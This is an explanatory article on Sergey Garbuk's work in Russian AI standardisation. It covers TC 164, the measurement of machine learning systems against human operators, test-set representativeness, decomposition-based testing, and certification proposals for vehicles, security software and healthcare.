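# Sergey Garbuk on AI safety, trustworthiness and testing standards

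## Garbuk's role and why machine learning is hard to verify

Sergey Garbuk is a Russian specialist in technical standards for artificial intelligence. Since 2019 he has chaired Technical Committee 164 (TC 164), which drafts Russia's national standards in the field. His work there concerns how to establish that a machine learning system, which learns its rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer, is fit for a job in which its mistakes could injure people.

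Garbuk joined HSE University in Moscow in 2018 and served as Director for Research Projects. The duties included building up a portfolio of research contracts and coordinating the departments that carried them out, according to HSE University's staff page *Sergey Garbuk*. By December 2025 Garbuk was Acting Director of VINITI, the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute for scientific and technical information, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *Yuri Hohlov presented a paper at the XIV International Scientific Conference*, an account of a standards conference that VINITI hosted. Garbuk also wrote a 2020 book with Gubinskiy on AI strategies and military uses.

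### The committee and its standards

A standard is a published document that sets terms, requirements or test methods so that different people can use the same ones. If two hospitals test two diagnostic programs, each with its own images and its own definition of an error, nobody can compare the two scores. A standard test method makes the comparison possible. Russian national standards carry the prefix GOST R. A preliminary national standard, or PNST, applies for a trial period.

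Rosstandart, the federal agency for standards and measurement, created TC 164 by an order of 25 July 2019, and the committee first met on 6 August. Garbuk set out its programme in the slides for that meeting (TC 164, 2019). The committee mirrors ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI subcommittee run jointly by the two main international standards organisations. TC 164 votes for Russia in SC 42, sends experts to its projects and adapts its documents for Russian use. Rosstandart and the Institute of Standardization supervise the work, according to Lomonosov Moscow State University (2024).

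By the end of 2022 the committee had 63 member organisations and 40 approved documents, made up of 26 national standards and 14 preliminary ones, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *IIS took an active part in the work of the Technical committee*. Members had also drafted 54 more. The federal budget paid for 46 of those drafts, including 22 standards for measuring quality that came with test data sets, which are examples kept out of training and used to measure how well a system performs. Some organisations paid for their own drafts, including Yandex, a Russian technology company and large AI developer.

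Some of the committee's standards contain no test. Two that took effect on 1 May 2026 adapt recent international documents. GOST R 72514-2026 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people, and GOST R 72515-2026 provides a vocabulary for transparency. *Yuri Hohlov spoke at the IT&MM 2026 plenary session* (Ershova, 2026) summarises both. An organisation could follow them fully and still not know how often its system is wrong. Garbuk's argument depends on standards that come with a test data set.

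Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether a product, process or system meets stated requirements. Certification is one form of it, in which a certification body does the assessment and issues a certificate. Garbuk's 2019 slides include an example of each. The first is IBM's August 2018 proposal that companies developing AI should prepare and publish a "supplier's declaration of conformity" for their own systems. This is conformity assessment without certification, because the supplier assesses its own system. The second is a scheme in which testers give the same test data to an AI system and to a qualified human operator, check the system's results against quality requirements, and issue a certificate if it meets them.

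### The case for standard tests

Garbuk stated the main thesis in HSE University's announcement of white papers on AI conformity assessment from TC 164 and its Indian and Russian partners. Garbuk said that standard requirements for test methods and "objective confirmation of compliance of systems with established requirements" for function and safety will lower barriers to AI in dangerous uses. Together with the 2019 slides, this suggests roughly the following reasoning.

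Lack of trust keeps AI out of critical applications, where a wrong decision can endanger life or health or cause serious environmental or economic damage.

Premise 2: Trust in such uses requires objective confirmation that a system meets set requirements for function and safety.

Premise 3: Objective confirmation requires standard test methods.

Conclusion: Standard test methods, together with confirmation that particular systems pass them, will open critical applications to AI.

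The claim about lack of trust is plausible but thinly supported. In his slides, Garbuk attributes the distrust to a lack of performance guarantees, decisions whose logic is hidden, and "adversarial" attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool the system. The slides contain no evidence of how much of the reluctance in medicine or transport comes from these causes rather than from cost or legal liability. Garbuk also names two other obstacles to AI in general, which are that it is hard to measure and hard to fit into existing information systems. Premise 1 is therefore safest if it presents lack of trust as one barrier among several.

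Premise 2 depends on what "trust" means, and Garbuk equates trusted systems with quality systems in the title of one slide. SC 42 has a working group on "trustworthiness", and TC 164 named the matching Russian group "Quality of AI systems". Garbuk breaks trust into functionality, safety and predictability. A system is functional if it exceeds a set threshold on its task, for instance by doing no worse than a qualified human. It is safe if it creates no unacceptable threat to users, bystanders or the environment. It is predictable if, with a set probability, it meets both requirements under all the conditions in which it may have to work.

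This definition makes trust a property that a laboratory can measure rather than an attitude that people have, so the premise becomes true almost by definition. That leaves a gap in the argument, because the reluctance that blocks critical uses belongs to doctors, passengers and officials, and a certificate may or may not change their minds. Garbuk (2020) argued in *The features of using the concept of "trust" in the area of artificial intelligence* that the word's history in the human sciences limits how far engineers can borrow it, and that ignoring those limits could be dangerous.

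Premise 3 looks the most secure, since two testers with different methods measure different things. But predictability is a demanding requirement for any method, because a tester can try only some of the conditions a system will meet and needs grounds for drawing conclusions about the rest. Most of the grounds that testers have with ordinary software are missing with machine learning.

### Five features of machine learning

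In *Automating Intelligent Systems* (2024), Garbuk and Anastasia Ugleva, a philosopher at HSE University, list five features that set machine learning apart. They go on to argue that technical regulation alone misses ethical risks. The list comes from an article Garbuk published alone in 2022. It describes the technology, and readers have to infer the consequences for verification.

Ordinary verification starts from a written specification. Someone compares the program with it, runs test cases that exercise each part, and after any change reruns the cases it could affect. This assumes that a person can look at a step in the program and judge whether it is right.

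Machine learning is not fully interpretable. By this, Garbuk and Ugleva mean that no person, however well qualified, can use externally supported criteria to judge whether a substantial share of the algorithm's operations on data are right or wrong. A line in a payroll program that deducts tax at 13 per cent can be checked against the tax code, but there is no such standard for a single number among the millions inside a neural network. Garbuk and Ugleva contrast learned systems with a database or an operating system such as Windows, where the operator controls the method and can in principle trace the answer. With a learned system, the operator sets only the conditions of the problem, and the algorithm does not divide into parts that someone could inspect one by one. People know the procedure that trained the system but, in effect, not the one that makes the decision. A verifier therefore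 learns little from reading the program and has to run it and observe the results.

The next feature is dependence on specially prepared data sets, which contain worked examples of the task. In ordinary software, a specification defines what the program should do. Here the examples define much of it, so a gap in them is in effect an undocumented gap in the specification. Checking the program without checking the data therefore misses much of what determines its behaviour. Garbuk and Ugleva note that a training set can also form automatically, in which case there may be no one who can explain its contents.

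A learned system can also keep learning in use, as its owner adds new examples to the training data. Retraining can change any part of the system's behaviour, whereas a programmer updating a conventional program usually changes a known part of it for a stated reason. A developer can avoid this problem by freezing the system after release, but then the system never improves. Garbuk and Ugleva add that data can become more confidential as they accumulate. An outside tester who was allowed to see the original data may therefore not be allowed to see the enlarged set.

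Machine learning's universality makes it commercially valuable. It can use accumulated experience to take on tasks for which nobody has a knowledge-based model of the thing in question. Garbuk and Ugleva give the example of medicine, where no one has an adequate model of the human body or even of its separate organs, but hospitals and sensors have produced enormous records of illness and treatment. Without such a model, verification loses an independent check. An engineer who doubts a program for calculating loads on a bridge can work out the answer from mechanics, but someone who doubts a machine-learning system's diagnosis can mostly compare it only with other recorded diagnoses, which may share the same faults. Garbuk and Ugleva themselves draw a different consequence, that automation spreads into work once reserved for people and so raises the question of whether society accepts it.

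The last difficulty is that the system has to be compared with a human operator, such as a driver. No driver, human or artificial, avoids every mistake, so the requirement has to be set relative to human performance rather than as strict correctness, which can be required of a payroll program. Testers must therefore measure people as well as machines and decide which people count as qualified. Garbuk's 2019 slides mention data that human senses cannot perceive or that has too many dimensions for a person to handle, and outperforming a human on tasks with such data would show very little.

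Of the five, incomplete interpretability and dependence on data are properties of the technique itself. Retraining is a choice, and the comparison with a human arises because people use these systems for jobs that humans used to do. But all five are reasons to measure what a program does rather than examine how it works. Garbuk calls the discipline of making such measurements applied intellimetry.

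### Where testing falls in a system's life

If verification has to rely on measurement, the timing of measurements matters. Garbuk and Ugleva use a seven-stage model of the life cycle, also from Garbuk's 2022 article.

The process begins with design (marked R in Garbuk and Ugleva's diagram), in which developers settle what the system is for and choose among standard solutions. Training follows (L1). Testers then examine the system before it enters service (T1). Garbuk and Ugleva see two possible errors at this stage: gathering the test data badly and misjudging the functional characteristics, their term for the quality measures that determine whether a system can serve its purpose. Once the system is in use (U), new data arrive, and the developer may try retraining it on them (L2). The retrained system goes through a second test (T2), and if the retraining has succeeded, the developer modifies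 the working system (M).

A made-up case shows what T2 is for. Suppose a hospital buys a program that finds fractures on X-rays, on condition that it finds at least 85 per cent of them in adults and at least 85 per cent in children. Before release, testers run it on 1,000 images that contain fractures, 800 from adults and 200 from children. The program finds 760 of the adult fractures (95 per cent) and 180 of the children's (90 per cent), so it passes. Over the next year the hospital treats mostly adults, and the developer retrains the program on the new images. The new version finds 784 of the adult fractures (98 per cent) but only 150 of the children's (75 per cent). Retraining on mostly adult images has improved its results for adults, but it no longer meets the hospital's condition for children. The original test report was accurate, but it doesn't cover the retrained version.

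The total number of fractures found has barely changed, from 940 to 934, so a tester who looked only at that total would probably approve the new version.

In Garbuk's model, the hospital keeps the old version until the retrained one has passed its test. This is a sensible safeguard, but it works only if the second test is as broad as the first. With a conventional program, a developer can argue that a repair to the printing function does not affect the tax calculation, and can test less. A developer cannot make that argument about an algorithm that does not divide into parts. The model also assumes that retraining happens in distinct rounds. If a system adjusted itself continuously, there would be no obvious moment to stop and run T2.

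### A poor system and a misused one

Even a well-tested system will sometimes fail in service, and Garbuk and Ugleva trace such failures to two main causes. The first is low quality, meaning that the system's functional characteristics fall short of the task's requirements, perhaps because the training data contained too little information or the learning method had weaknesses. The second is use outside the intended operating conditions, the range of circumstances in which the system should work and its test results should hold. They attribute such use to poor preparation of the operator.

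Driving is the clearest example. Garbuk and Ugleva cite SAE J3016, the American car engineers' standard on driving automation, which ties the safe use of an automated vehicle to its surroundings, place and time, and features of the traffic and the road. Suppose a maker has tested a car for dry motorways in daylight. If the car misreads a lane marking on a dry motorway at noon, it has failed in conditions the test was meant to cover. But the test result would still be valid if the owner took the car onto a snow-covered track at night and it left the road, because the test didn't cover snow.

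So only the failure on the motorway is always a reason to distrust the car. Garbuk and Ugleva put this more cautiously, writing that low quality "may" lead to a loss of trust and that a breach of operating conditions is "not always" an objective ground for one. But the stronger claim follows from Garbuk's definition of trust as meeting requirements under stated conditions, because a failure contradicts that trust only if it happens under those conditions.

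The qualifier "not always" matters, however, because a manufacturer could draw the conditions so narrowly that nearly every accident fell outside them, or so vaguely that no driver could tell when the car had left them. In either case the accident would reflect badly on the product, and blaming the driver would be too easy. A breach also doesn't always involve a badly prepared operator. Fog can settle on a motorway while the driver is doing everything right, and a car that gives no warning that its sensors can no longer detect the road is itself defective.

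Garbuk and Ugleva concede that people who see a system fail outside its operating conditions may still stop trusting it, and they expect this loss of trust to hold back AI technology as a whole.

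## How Garbuk proposes to measure AI systems

Garbuk developed the measuring method in stages between 2017 and 2025. The first works use the human operator as the standard of comparison, and the later ones deal with the quality of the test itself.

### From the human operator to intellimetry

In 2017 Garbuk worked at the Foundation for Advanced Research, a Russian state agency that funds defence technology. He worked there on software that processes the output of security monitoring equipment. *Intelligent automated tools for theme-based data processing used in security systems* (Garbuk, 2017) introduced quality indicators that compare the performance of such software with that of a human operator on the same tasks. The goal, he wrote in *The prospects of implementation of intellectual technologies*, was processing "with quality equal to a human operator". In *Competitive quality assessment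 of intellectual data processing technologies*, Garbuk and Bakeev (2017) reviewed Russian and foreign machine learning competitions and proposed an assessment method based on the same comparison.

A competition ranks programs on shared data, but a buyer can't tell from the ranking whether the winner is good enough. To judge that, the buyer needs to know how well people do the same task. If the best program finds 90 per cent of the intruders on camera footage, that is a poor result when guards find 97 per cent but an impressive one when they find 70 per cent.

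A program and human guards can get the same score and still make different mistakes. Guards who miss a tenth of the intruders will mostly miss people who are far away or in bad light. A program with the same score might miss people in plain view whose clothing is unlike anything in its training data, and an intruder who discovered this could exploit it every time.

Garbuk (2018), in *Intellimetry as a way to ensure AI trustworthiness*, proposed making applied intellimetry a separate field with its own basic concepts and problems. The name recalls metrology, the science of measurement, which has well-developed ideas about instruments, errors and calibration. The new name is of little use unless some of those ideas also apply to software. Garbuk and two co-authors returned to the question of whether they do six years later.

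### The test data set as a measuring instrument

*Metrological Model of the Process of Assessing the Functional Characteristics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Garbuk, Shamina and Yashin, 2024) treats the evaluation of an AI system as analogous to the conformity assessment of measuring equipment. The test data set serves as the instrument. Its representativeness, or how well it covers the variety of intended operating conditions, determines the measurement error.

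A folder of test images can be called a measuring instrument, like a kitchen scale. The object on the scale corresponds to the AI system, its weight to a functional characteristic such as the share of pedestrians the system finds in service, and the reading to the system's test score. If two testers run the same program and count its mistakes in the same way, their scores can differ only because their data differ, so the data are the natural place to look for measurement error.

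A short calculation shows how poor representativeness becomes error. (The formula and the numbers are an illustration and do not come from the paper.) Divide the intended operating conditions into kinds, numbered *k*. Let *p*ₖ be the share of kind *k* in real use, *q*ₖ its share in the test data, and *a*ₖ the share of such cases that the system gets right. Then:

True value = Σ *p*ₖ*a*ₖ

Test reading = Σ *q*ₖ*a*ₖ

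Error = Σ (*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ)*a*ₖ

A detector might find 95 per cent of pedestrians by day and 70 per cent at night. If 60 per cent of the pedestrians it encounters in service appear by day, it finds 85 per cent overall. If 90 per cent of those in the test data appear by day, the test gives 92.5 per cent, which is 7.5 points too high. Collecting twice as many images in the same proportions would not reduce this error, because a larger test set reduces only the random part of the error, which comes from which images the testers happened to pick.

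The formula also shows the weakest point of the analogy with a scale, which is that the error of a test data set depends on the system under test. A scale that reads 50 grams too high does so whether it is weighing flour or sugar. But a second detector that finds 85 per cent of pedestrians both by day and at night would score 85 per cent on the same lopsided data, with no error. Testers therefore cannot assign a single error figure to a data set and apply it to every product.

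Garbuk, Shamina and Yashin propose three measurement models, which use reference data sets, an assessment of how representative the test set is, and reference machine learning algorithms. Each may work much like ordinary calibration.

The tester can also run a system on both the working test set and a better reference set, and use the difference between the two scores to estimate the error. This method is simple, but somebody has to show that the reference set is representative, and if a good reference set is available for every test, there is little reason to use the working set.

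Assessing representativeness directly does not require the second data set. The tester examines how fully the test data cover the relevant conditions and estimates the possible error from what is missing. In the pedestrian example, 30 per cent of the test cases are by day when they should be at night. The error therefore cannot exceed 30 per cent of the difference between the detector's best and worst results. If the tester knows nothing about that difference, the limit is 30 points, which is too high to be of much use.

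A reference algorithm corresponds to a weight of known mass. Its quality under the intended conditions is already known, so a different score on a new data set points to a fault in the data. But a correction based on one algorithm may be wrong for another. If the first detector is the reference algorithm, the tester will conclude that the data set inflates scores by 7.5 points. Subtracting 7.5 points from the second detector's score would give 77.5 per cent, when the right answer is 85. A reference algorithm is useful only if it has roughly the same weaknesses as the system under test, which the tester may not know in advance.

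All three models therefore require some prior knowledge of which conditions matter. For the pedestrian detector, I assumed that only day and night mattered. A real tester would have to justify that choice and could easily overlook rain.

### Dividing a task into elementary functions

In *Decomposition method of functional characteristics of artificial intelligence systems*, Garbuk (2025) offers a general way to justify the list of environmental factors that a test must vary. The method requires a classification of elementary intellectual functions, modelled on the functional structure of human intelligence. All functions in one class would have the same requirements for varying test conditions.

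A tester would break a system's task into elementary functions, find the class of each, and look up the factors for that class. For example, a test of finding an object in a picture might vary the light, distance and angle, and a test of recognising a spoken word might vary the accent and background noise. A voice-controlled camera would need to be tested on both sets of factors. If a standard fixed the factors for each class, a manufacturer could no longer make a test easier by leaving out a difficult one.

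The human analogy is reasonable for describing tasks, because people already have words for the parts of their own work. Garbuk's bibliography accordingly includes works on psychology and the brain, from Sechenov's *Reflexes of the Brain* to Goldberg's *The Executive Brain*, as well as a document on metrological terms. The analogy is much less reliable for identifying possible failures. A neural network may have learned to recognise tumours by relying on a hospital's label in the corner of the scan. A radiologist who can recognise a tumour will ignore the label, so a list based on human abilities would probably omit it.

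### What decomposition saves, and when it fails

The approach could greatly reduce the number of test cases needed. In an example that is not Garbuk's, a program that reads medical images is tested under 8 factors, each with 4 values, which gives 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. Testing every combination with 30 cases would take 1,966,080 cases.

If the task consists of two separate functions, each can be tested against only the factors that affect it. The scanner model, image noise, contrast and the patient's position affect the first function, which is finding a suspicious area. The area's size and shape, the patient's age and the presence of other disease affect the second, which is deciding whether the area is a tumour. With four factors each, the functions have 4⁴ = 256 combinations apiece, so together they need 512 combinations and 15,360 cases, less than one per cent of the original number.

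Even this smaller test is not very strict, because 30 faultless cases rule out only error rates above roughly 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A program that errs on a share *p* of cases has a probability of (1 − *p*)³⁰ of getting 30 independent cases right, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 9.5 per cent. To rule out error rates above 1 per cent, the tester would need 299 faultless cases per combination, or 153,088 in all.

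The saving also depends on the two functions being independent. Suppose one scanner model blurs fine detail, and the program finds every suspicious area on images from that scanner but misjudges the small ones. The test of the first function includes these images but checks only whether the program finds the areas. The test of the second function includes small areas, but only on images from another scanner. The program passes both tests, yet it will misjudge small areas in a hospital that uses the first scanner.

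A tester who suspects this can add the scanner model to the second function's factors. If all four factors of the first function turn out to affect the second, the saving disappears:

| Test design | Combinations | Cases at 30 each |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 8 factors together | 65,536 | 1,966,080 |
| Two independent functions | 512 | 15,360 |
| Scanner model also affects the second function | 1,280 | 38,400 |
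| All four factors of the first function also affect the second | 65,792 | 1,973,760 |

As a less demanding compromise, the tester can run the whole program on every pairing of a value from one function's factors with a value from the other's. This adds 256 pairings, or at most 7,680 cases, and would expose the problem with small areas on the blurry scanner. It could still miss a fault that appears only when three factors coincide. Decomposition is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about a particular system, which the tester has to check with some tests of the whole system. Garbuk and Ugleva themselves observe that a learned algorithm does not divide into parts that can be inspected separately, which is a reason not to assume that the functions are independent.

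### Tyukin's limits on verification

The mathematician Ivan Tyukin raises a more general difficulty in *On the Limits of Verifiable Robustness and Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Built from Empirical Data* (2025), which presents a theorem about the stability of neural networks that sort inputs into two classes. A network is stable if a tiny change to an input does not change its answer. The theorem assumes that inputs from different classes lie at least a minimum distance apart, so the difficulty does not come from overlapping classes.

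Tyukin shows that for infinitely many data distributions, there is a network that makes no errors on the training or test data but is unstable on a large part of that data, meaning that arbitrarily small changes to those inputs reverse its answer. With *M* examples in total and any *q* between 0 and ½, at least (½ − *q*)*M* examples are unstable with probability at least 1 − exp(−2*q*²*M*). For 1,000 examples and *q* = 0.1, the probability that fewer than 400 are unstable is at most about two in a billion.

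A network of the same design can also be accurate and stable on the same data. The stable and unstable networks may have almost identical parameters or very different ones, so comparing a network's parameters with those of a known good network doesn't show whether it is stable. Each stable network is also unstable on some other data distributions. On some of these, it will probably appear stable on every example the tester has, then fail on a small share of new ones. If that share is one in a thousand, a test with 1,000 new examples has about a 37 per cent chance of finding no failures.

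The theorem means that perfect accuracy does not guarantee reliability. It proves that troublesome distributions exist, but not that chest X-rays or road scenes follow one. Testing can still be useful. In the first case, a random change of the right size is almost always harmful, so a tester who added random noise would very probably discover the instability. The rare failures on new examples are harder to deal with, and they limit what a test can show, much as in the example of the 30 faultless cases.

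Tyukin also argues that verification takes far more work than classification. A tester must check a trained model under all important conditions, including those absent from the data, and the number of points to check grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The number of combinations in the medical example grew in the same way, since each additional factor with four values multiplied it by four. Decomposition avoids this growth only to the extent that its assumption of independence holds.

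Mathematical certificates offer a partial alternative. Tyukin cites a method by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) that adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer. If that answer has probability at least *p*A and every other answer at most *p*B, it cannot change under any alteration smaller than

(σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)],

where σ is the spread of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This is a real guarantee, but Tyukin objects that it is computationally expensive, and it covers small alterations to one input. Replacing a hospital's scanner may alter every image by much more.

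### Measuring quality over time

Tyukin suggests that "dynamics" may offer a way around the results, because they apply to static situations and to models whose architecture does not change. Garbuk's most recent work uses "dynamic" in a different sense. He wrote it with D. E. Sharova, a head of division at Moscow's Department of Information Technologies, and it concerns repeated measurement of computer vision systems, which interpret images.

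In *Methods for Evaluating the Quality of Computer Vision Systems*, Sharova and Garbuk (2026) review existing methods and conclude that high accuracy does not guarantee good performance when the data or operating conditions change. They emphasise "significant operational factors", such as the equipment, the source of the data and how people use the system. They argue that accuracy scores are necessary but depend on the test set and can hide weak points.

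Several methods they describe are relevant to Tyukin's objection. In stress tests, testers add noise to images, compress them, lower their resolution or change their brightness. They can also try adversarial attacks. External validation uses data from entirely different sources. After release, an operator can track data drift, a change in the distribution of inputs, by comparing current data statistically with the original set. Sharova and Garbuk caution that drift does not always mean lower accuracy, so the operator has to compare the drift with the quality scores. Their review also expands the 2017 comparison with a human. Testers can measure the decisions of the person alone, the system alone and the two together, which is closer to how a hospital would use an image reader.

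In *Comprehensive Dynamic Quality Assessment of Computer Vision Systems*, Sharova and Garbuk (2026) combine such measures into one index, *Q*, with a value between 0 and 1. They put each indicator on a common scale, weight it by importance and aggregate the results. The indicators include accuracy, robustness to changes in data, transparency, effects on users and economic efficiency. Tracking *Q* over time should show whether a system is improving or deteriorating. They propose the method for both certification tests and monitoring after release.

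Monitoring makes the data more representative, because they come from the conditions in which the system works. It also adds cases every day, so rare failures are more likely to appear. But nobody can measure accuracy without knowing the right answers, and in medicine these may arrive months later, if at all. A more serious problem is that monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened. That may be acceptable for photo-sorting software, but in a critical application the first failure may be the accident that the test was supposed to prevent.

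The single index *Q* can rise even when a system becomes less robust. Suppose, for illustration, that *Q* is a weighted average with weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for robustness and 0.2 for economic efficiency. A system that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 on these has a *Q* of 0.82. If an update changes the scores to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9, *Q* rises to 0.84, because the gain in economic efficiency outweighs the considerable loss of robustness. Sharova and Garbuk warn in their review that composite indices can hide important details and that the choice of weights is partly subjective. For certification, a separate minimum for each safety-related indicator would be safer than a minimum for *Q* alone.

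The 2026 papers therefore answer part of Tyukin's objection. Stress tests can reveal widespread instability, and monitoring can reveal problems that the original test missed. Neither guarantees how a system will behave on untested inputs, and measuring a model repeatedly does not make it the kind of changing model that Tyukin has in mind. Garbuk's definition of predictability partly allows for this, since a system has to meet its requirements only with a set probability. Such a probability makes sense when cases arise naturally, but it gives much less protection against an attacker, who can search for a rare input that makes the system fail and use it repeatedly.

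### General-purpose models

This approach assumes that someone can describe the system's intended operating conditions. That is hard for a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, because users may ask it for a poem, a contract or a diagnosis. The shares *p*ₖ in the error formula would have no fixed values, and the list of kinds would have no clear end. The mix of requests could also change, so a test set that was representative one month might not be the next.

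Garbuk calls the 2025 approach universal but frames it around "specific applications" in planned operating conditions, and both papers with Sharova concern computer vision. This leaves open how to measure general-purpose systems. Decomposition is the most promising proposal for doing so, because a limited set of elementary functions might underlie an unlimited variety of tasks. Interactions between functions are again the problem. Just 20 functions would form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and a model working through a long task may use many functions in succession, with each step depending on the last.

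A more modest solution is to assess one use at a time. If a hospital wants a language model to draft discharge letters, it can specify the language, the types of patient and the records the model will receive. Garbuk's method can then apply much as it does to a system that reads images. The result would cover only that use, and there would need to be some way to keep staff to it, since a model that drafts discharge letters will usually answer questions about doses too.

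## Requirements and certification for critical uses

A test shows only whether a system meets its requirements, so a car can pass every test and still be dangerous if an important requirement is missing. In *Peculiarities of justification of a representative set of requirements for intelligent vehicles*, Garbuk (2023) therefore asks how to choose the requirements for a car that uses AI. He proposes a "representative" set, one that provides the necessary guarantees of function and safety if the car meets every requirement in it. He argues that the lack of an accepted or legally established way to justify such a set is holding back AI in vehicles.

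### Whose expectations the requirements must cover

Garbuk wants the requirements to reflect the expectations of consumers, developers, suppliers, regulators and other interested parties, which in the case of cars presumably include pedestrians. These groups want different things, and leaving one out can make a test easy to cheat. For example, if a standard limits only the share of pedestrians that a car fails to detect, a manufacturer could meet it with a car that brakes at every shadow, which would throw passengers about and cause rear-end collisions. Passengers and other drivers would ask for a limit on needless braking, which would rule out such a car.

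Garbuk considers these groups' priorities as well as their expectations. But somebody has to decide how many needless stops are worth one avoided collision. Statistics cannot settle that, and the choice is political even if it ends up as a number in a technical standard.

The requirements apply both to the vehicle and to the processes of its life cycle. If engineers accidentally train the software on images that testers will later use, the car will get an excellent score that does not reflect how it will behave on the road. Testers cannot discover this mistake by watching the car, but they can from records of where the training data came from. The car itself must also be tested, because good records do not show that it stops for a child.

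Every requirement for the vehicle itself applies only under the intended operating conditions, which Garbuk defines by the factors that can vary. For a car, these would include light, weather, traffic and the state of the road. To keep the number of combinations manageable, he divides the vehicle into functional subsystems and then into individual algorithms, an early form of the decomposition method.

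Garbuk's references include a chapter by M. L. Cummings on adapting human licensing examinations to autonomous systems. A driving examiner can pass someone after less than an hour because people are similar enough that a learner who handles one roundabout will probably handle the next. An examiner can't assume this of a neural network, which is why Garbuk needs to account for the factors and their combinations.

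### One requirement, from expectation to certificate

A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing expects the approaching car to stop. The following example uses real standards and invented numbers to show how that expectation is connected to a test.

The expectation must first become measurable. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 14 metres every second. If the system takes half a second to react and the brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second squared on dry asphalt, the car needs 23 metres to stop, so the software must detect the pedestrian at least that far away. On packed snow, where the brakes might achieve only 2 metres per second squared, the minimum distance rises to 55 metres.

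This makes decomposition harder. A slippery road more than doubles the distance at which the detector has to work, but a tester who divides the car into a detector and brakes would naturally assign grip to the brakes, because poor grip doesn't blur the camera's image. The tester can address this by working out what each subsystem requires of the others before testing any of them separately, but would not find the problem from the list of factors for the detector alone.

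*White Papers* (Chakraborty, Garbuk and colleagues, 2024), a joint Indian and Russian report on AI conformity assessment, lists the Russian standards relevant to choosing a test method. GOST R 70251-2022 sets requirements for testing algorithms that detect and recognise obstacles. Five companion standards from the same year cover merging raw sensor data, intersection layout, the behaviour of other road users, road signs, and kerbs and lanes. This division into algorithms is much the same as the one Garbuk recommends.

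The pass mark is based on how well qualified people do the same task. Suppose qualified drivers notice 98 per cent of pedestrians in time, and the system detects 988 out of 1,000. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the system's true rate is 98.1 to 99.5 per cent, so the system passes because the whole interval is above the drivers' rate. A system that detected 985 would fail despite scoring higher than the drivers, because its interval is 97.7 to 99.3 per cent and its true rate could still be below theirs.

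Even the pass is uncertain, because the drivers' 98 per cent is also an estimate. If it comes from a separate sample of 1,000 scenes, the system's advantage is 0.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.1 points. The testers would need roughly 1,900 scenes for each side to establish that the system is better. Comparing the system with a human operator therefore roughly doubles the size of this test and adds the cost of the drivers.

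A certification body could then certify this version of the detector for the tested speeds and conditions. The other algorithms, the brakes and finally the whole vehicle have to pass as well, because detecting a pedestrian does not guarantee that the car will stop.

### Software that guards information

Garbuk's *Tasks of technical regulation of intelligent information security systems* (2021), which the vehicle paper cites, deals with security software, including programs that learn to recognise intrusions or malicious files. TC 164's definition, quoted in Alexey Markov's *Topical Issues in Conformity Assessment of Intelligent Information Security Tools* (2022), covers tools that cannot be created without specially prepared data describing a representative range of examples.

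A representative test set is much harder to build here than for cars, because an attacker can alter a malicious file until the software accepts it, while driving conditions such as snow do not adapt to defeat a camera. Even a test set that perfectly represents last year's attacks may therefore reveal little about how well the software will detect next month's. TC 164's standards programme for 2021–2024, which Chakraborty and colleagues reproduce, accordingly lists resistance to adversarial attacks among the guarantees that conformity assessment should provide. This would require testers who attack the software themselves and a regularly updated test set.

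Security software, unlike most AI, already has compulsory certification. Markov lists mandatory schemes run by the Ministry of Defence, the Federal Security Service (FSB) and the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC). Banks and others run voluntary schemes. But Markov warned in 2022 that the rules and methods for AI in information security were missing.

### The Indo-Russian proposals for healthcare and agriculture

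The joint white papers extend the approach to two fields where mistakes have serious consequences, though less sudden ones than on a road. Chakraborty and colleagues want common certification tests, uniform requirements for test data sets, mutual recognition of results between India and Russia, and a basis for mandatory safety requirements.

For healthcare, they propose assessing whether a system is effective, fair, reliable, safe and transparent, and whether it can serve millions of users, including people in remote villages. For agriculture, they list environmental and social impact, sustainability, scale, and benefits for farmers and consumers, such as higher yields, better food and lower prices.

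Some of these goals fit Garbuk's method well. For example, testers can give a program images of diseased leaves and count its mistakes. But they cannot use a test data set to show that a program will lower food prices, because prices depend on how many farmers use it and on the rest of the market. Benefiting consumers can also conflict with benefiting farmers, since a bumper harvest may lower prices so far that farmers earn less. Lower prices and benefits for both groups are reasonable aims for a government programme, but a certification body could not confirm them before a product goes on sale.

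Mutual recognition is also limited. India and Russia can use the same test method, but by Garbuk's reasoning they can accept each other's results only where the intended operating conditions match. For example, a program might detect a disease in 95 per cent of the relevant images from new scanners and 80 per cent of those from old ones. It would then detect 93.5 per cent of cases in a region where nine scanners out of ten are new, and 84.5 per cent where only three in ten are. If the requirement is 90 per cent, the program should pass in the first region and fail in the second.

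The partners planned to pilot the approach and develop quality measures and requirements, including comparison with a human operator. Afterwards they intended to create a joint laboratory for AI testing and promote the methods in international standards bodies, according to HSE University. In June 2024, experts were still working out the pilot's tasks, measures and data needs, according to *AI in Healthcare to be the Source of Soft Power* (2024) from RUSSOFT, the Russian software association that co-published the white papers.

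The AI pilot seems to have no published results, and the AI testing laboratory does not seem to have opened. The undated *Standardisation of AI solutions*, by the Indian branch of the Russian bank Sber, whose staff contributed to the white papers, still leaves a network of accredited testing centres to "the next stage". Systems that match a human in tests at these centres would receive a seal of approval from BRICS, the group of states that includes Russia and India. Plans for a Russian-Indian laboratory did appear after December 2025, but RUSSOFT's *India and Russia to establish UAV and satellite technology laboratory* describes a drone facility on a university campus.

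### How the ideas entered Russian standards

Garbuk's influence is much easier to see in Russia's own standards. The 2021–2024 programme derives its tasks from the features of machine learning that Garbuk and Ugleva later listed. It calls for standards on test methods, on the choice of requirements and operating conditions, and on measuring the abilities of human operators. It also warns against restricting how developers build their systems. In medicine, this work extended to separate standards for clinical evaluation, technical tests, and the control of changes in systems that keep learning.

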